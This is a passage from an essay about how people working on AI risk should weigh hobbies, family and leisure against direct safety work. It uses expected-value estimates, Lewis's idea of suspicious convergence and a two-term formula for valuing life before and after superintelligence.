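Rob Bensinger criticized the discussion for separating AI from family, friends and hobbies. He argued that a parent who wants their children to go to college should save money for it, but should also look for ways to keep AI from killing them first. How long and how happily those children live may depend almost entirely on how the arrival of advanced AI goes. Bensinger therefore refused to call work on AI risk self-sacrifice, and argued that the real sacrifice would be letting AI kill you and everyone you love, which would benefit nobody.

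This is right about what people care about, and it fits a remark in Railton's notes that some people think everything would lose its point if humanity were about to destroy itself. A person who restores a motorcycle for a daughter to ride has a stake in her being alive in twenty years, with roads to ride on.

An hour at the beach with their children is clearly better for the children than an hour of a parent's direct work on AI risk. At the rough average used earlier, an hour of direct work lowers the chance of extinction by 2.5 in ten billion. For a family of four with 40 more years each, the expected gain is about 1.3 seconds of life, shared between them. Even if safe AI would let each of them live another thousand years, the gain would be only about half a minute.

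The commenter on Salamon's essay who proposed the formula *aA* + *bB* made a similar point about money. Sending a child to a top American college costs about $200,000 more than a state school and might make their education 10% better, but nobody can buy a 10% cut in AI risk for $200,000. Direct work is worthwhile because its tiny effect reaches eight billion people, so the reason to do it has to include caring about strangers or being willing to do one's share if others do theirs. Bensinger might well agree, since the objection was to a way of thinking and not to how anyone spends their time.

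### Suspicious convergence

People who love their hobbies have an obvious motive to believe that hobbies also reduce AI risk. Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) describes someone who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When the listener turns out to care about human welfare instead, this person argues that it is the best way to improve that too. This could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. More likely, the person likes opera and went looking for reasons to support it.

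Even if enjoyment and helpfulness are related, it would still be surprising if a person's favourite activity were also the most helpful one for AI safety. Suppose someone rates 100 ways to spend an evening on both measures. If both ratings follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the most helpful activity will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for helpfulness. The person's favourite will on average be only about 1.25 above it, which makes it a good choice for AI safety but usually far from the best.

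Lewis's warning applies much more to some arguments for hobbies than to others. It isn't surprising that people rest best by doing something they enjoy, because enjoyment is part of how rest works, or that a first hour of leisure can be worth more than a sixtieth hour of work. But a person who has always loved ancient Egypt should be suspicious if they conclude that Egyptology is the outside subject AI safety most needs. They could ask whether they would have recommended Egyptology to a colleague who found it dull.

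People who love their work deserve the same suspicion. Some safety researchers find AI fascinating, are paid and admired for studying it, and conclude that the world needs them to do it for 60 hours a week. That conclusion is as convenient as the hobbyist's if they feel virtuous when they stay late.

### Giving leisure a value of its own

In the formula *aA* + *bB*, *A* is how well things go after superintelligence and *B* is how well they go before it. As long as *b* is above zero, a hobby can be the better use of an hour even if it does nothing for *A*. If direct work does nothing for *B*, such a hobby is better when *b* times what it adds to *B* is greater than *a* times what the work would have added to *A*. People who make the doubtful claim because they think they need it to justify keeping the motorcycle may therefore not need it.

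Someone who accepts this can say that they ride because they love it, and that riding may slightly reduce their contribution to AI safety. Many effective altruists already talk this way about money. They pledge a tenth of their income to charity and don't claim that spending the rest on rent and holidays is the best way to help the poor. A researcher could similarly decide how much of the week to give to AI risk and use those hours as effectively as possible, without having to justify their evenings in the same way.

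Valuing leisure for its own sake also makes it easier to think clearly about the evidence. A person who needs Egyptology to be useful will be tempted to overrate the chance that it leads to a great idea. Someone who just likes it can admit that the chance is small, and has no reason to log their hours or watch for results, habits that reduced enjoyment in Etkin's experiments. Tonietto and colleagues didn't test whether people enjoy leisure more when they see it as worthwhile in itself, since the articles their participants read called leisure wasteful, unproductive or productive.

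This argument doesn't determine how large *b* should be, and the enormous ratios above give an impartial person a reason to make it small. Nor does the argument apply to someone who cares only about AI safety, but people can be wrong about whether that describes them. Before Salamon put off having a child, she tried hard to find out whether the part of her that doesn't follow arguments, which she calls her "animal", would accept waiting. It seemed that it would, but it didn't. After reading this, Bensinger wrote that having children could be wise even if it does nothing directly for AI safety, because an important part of a person may want them.
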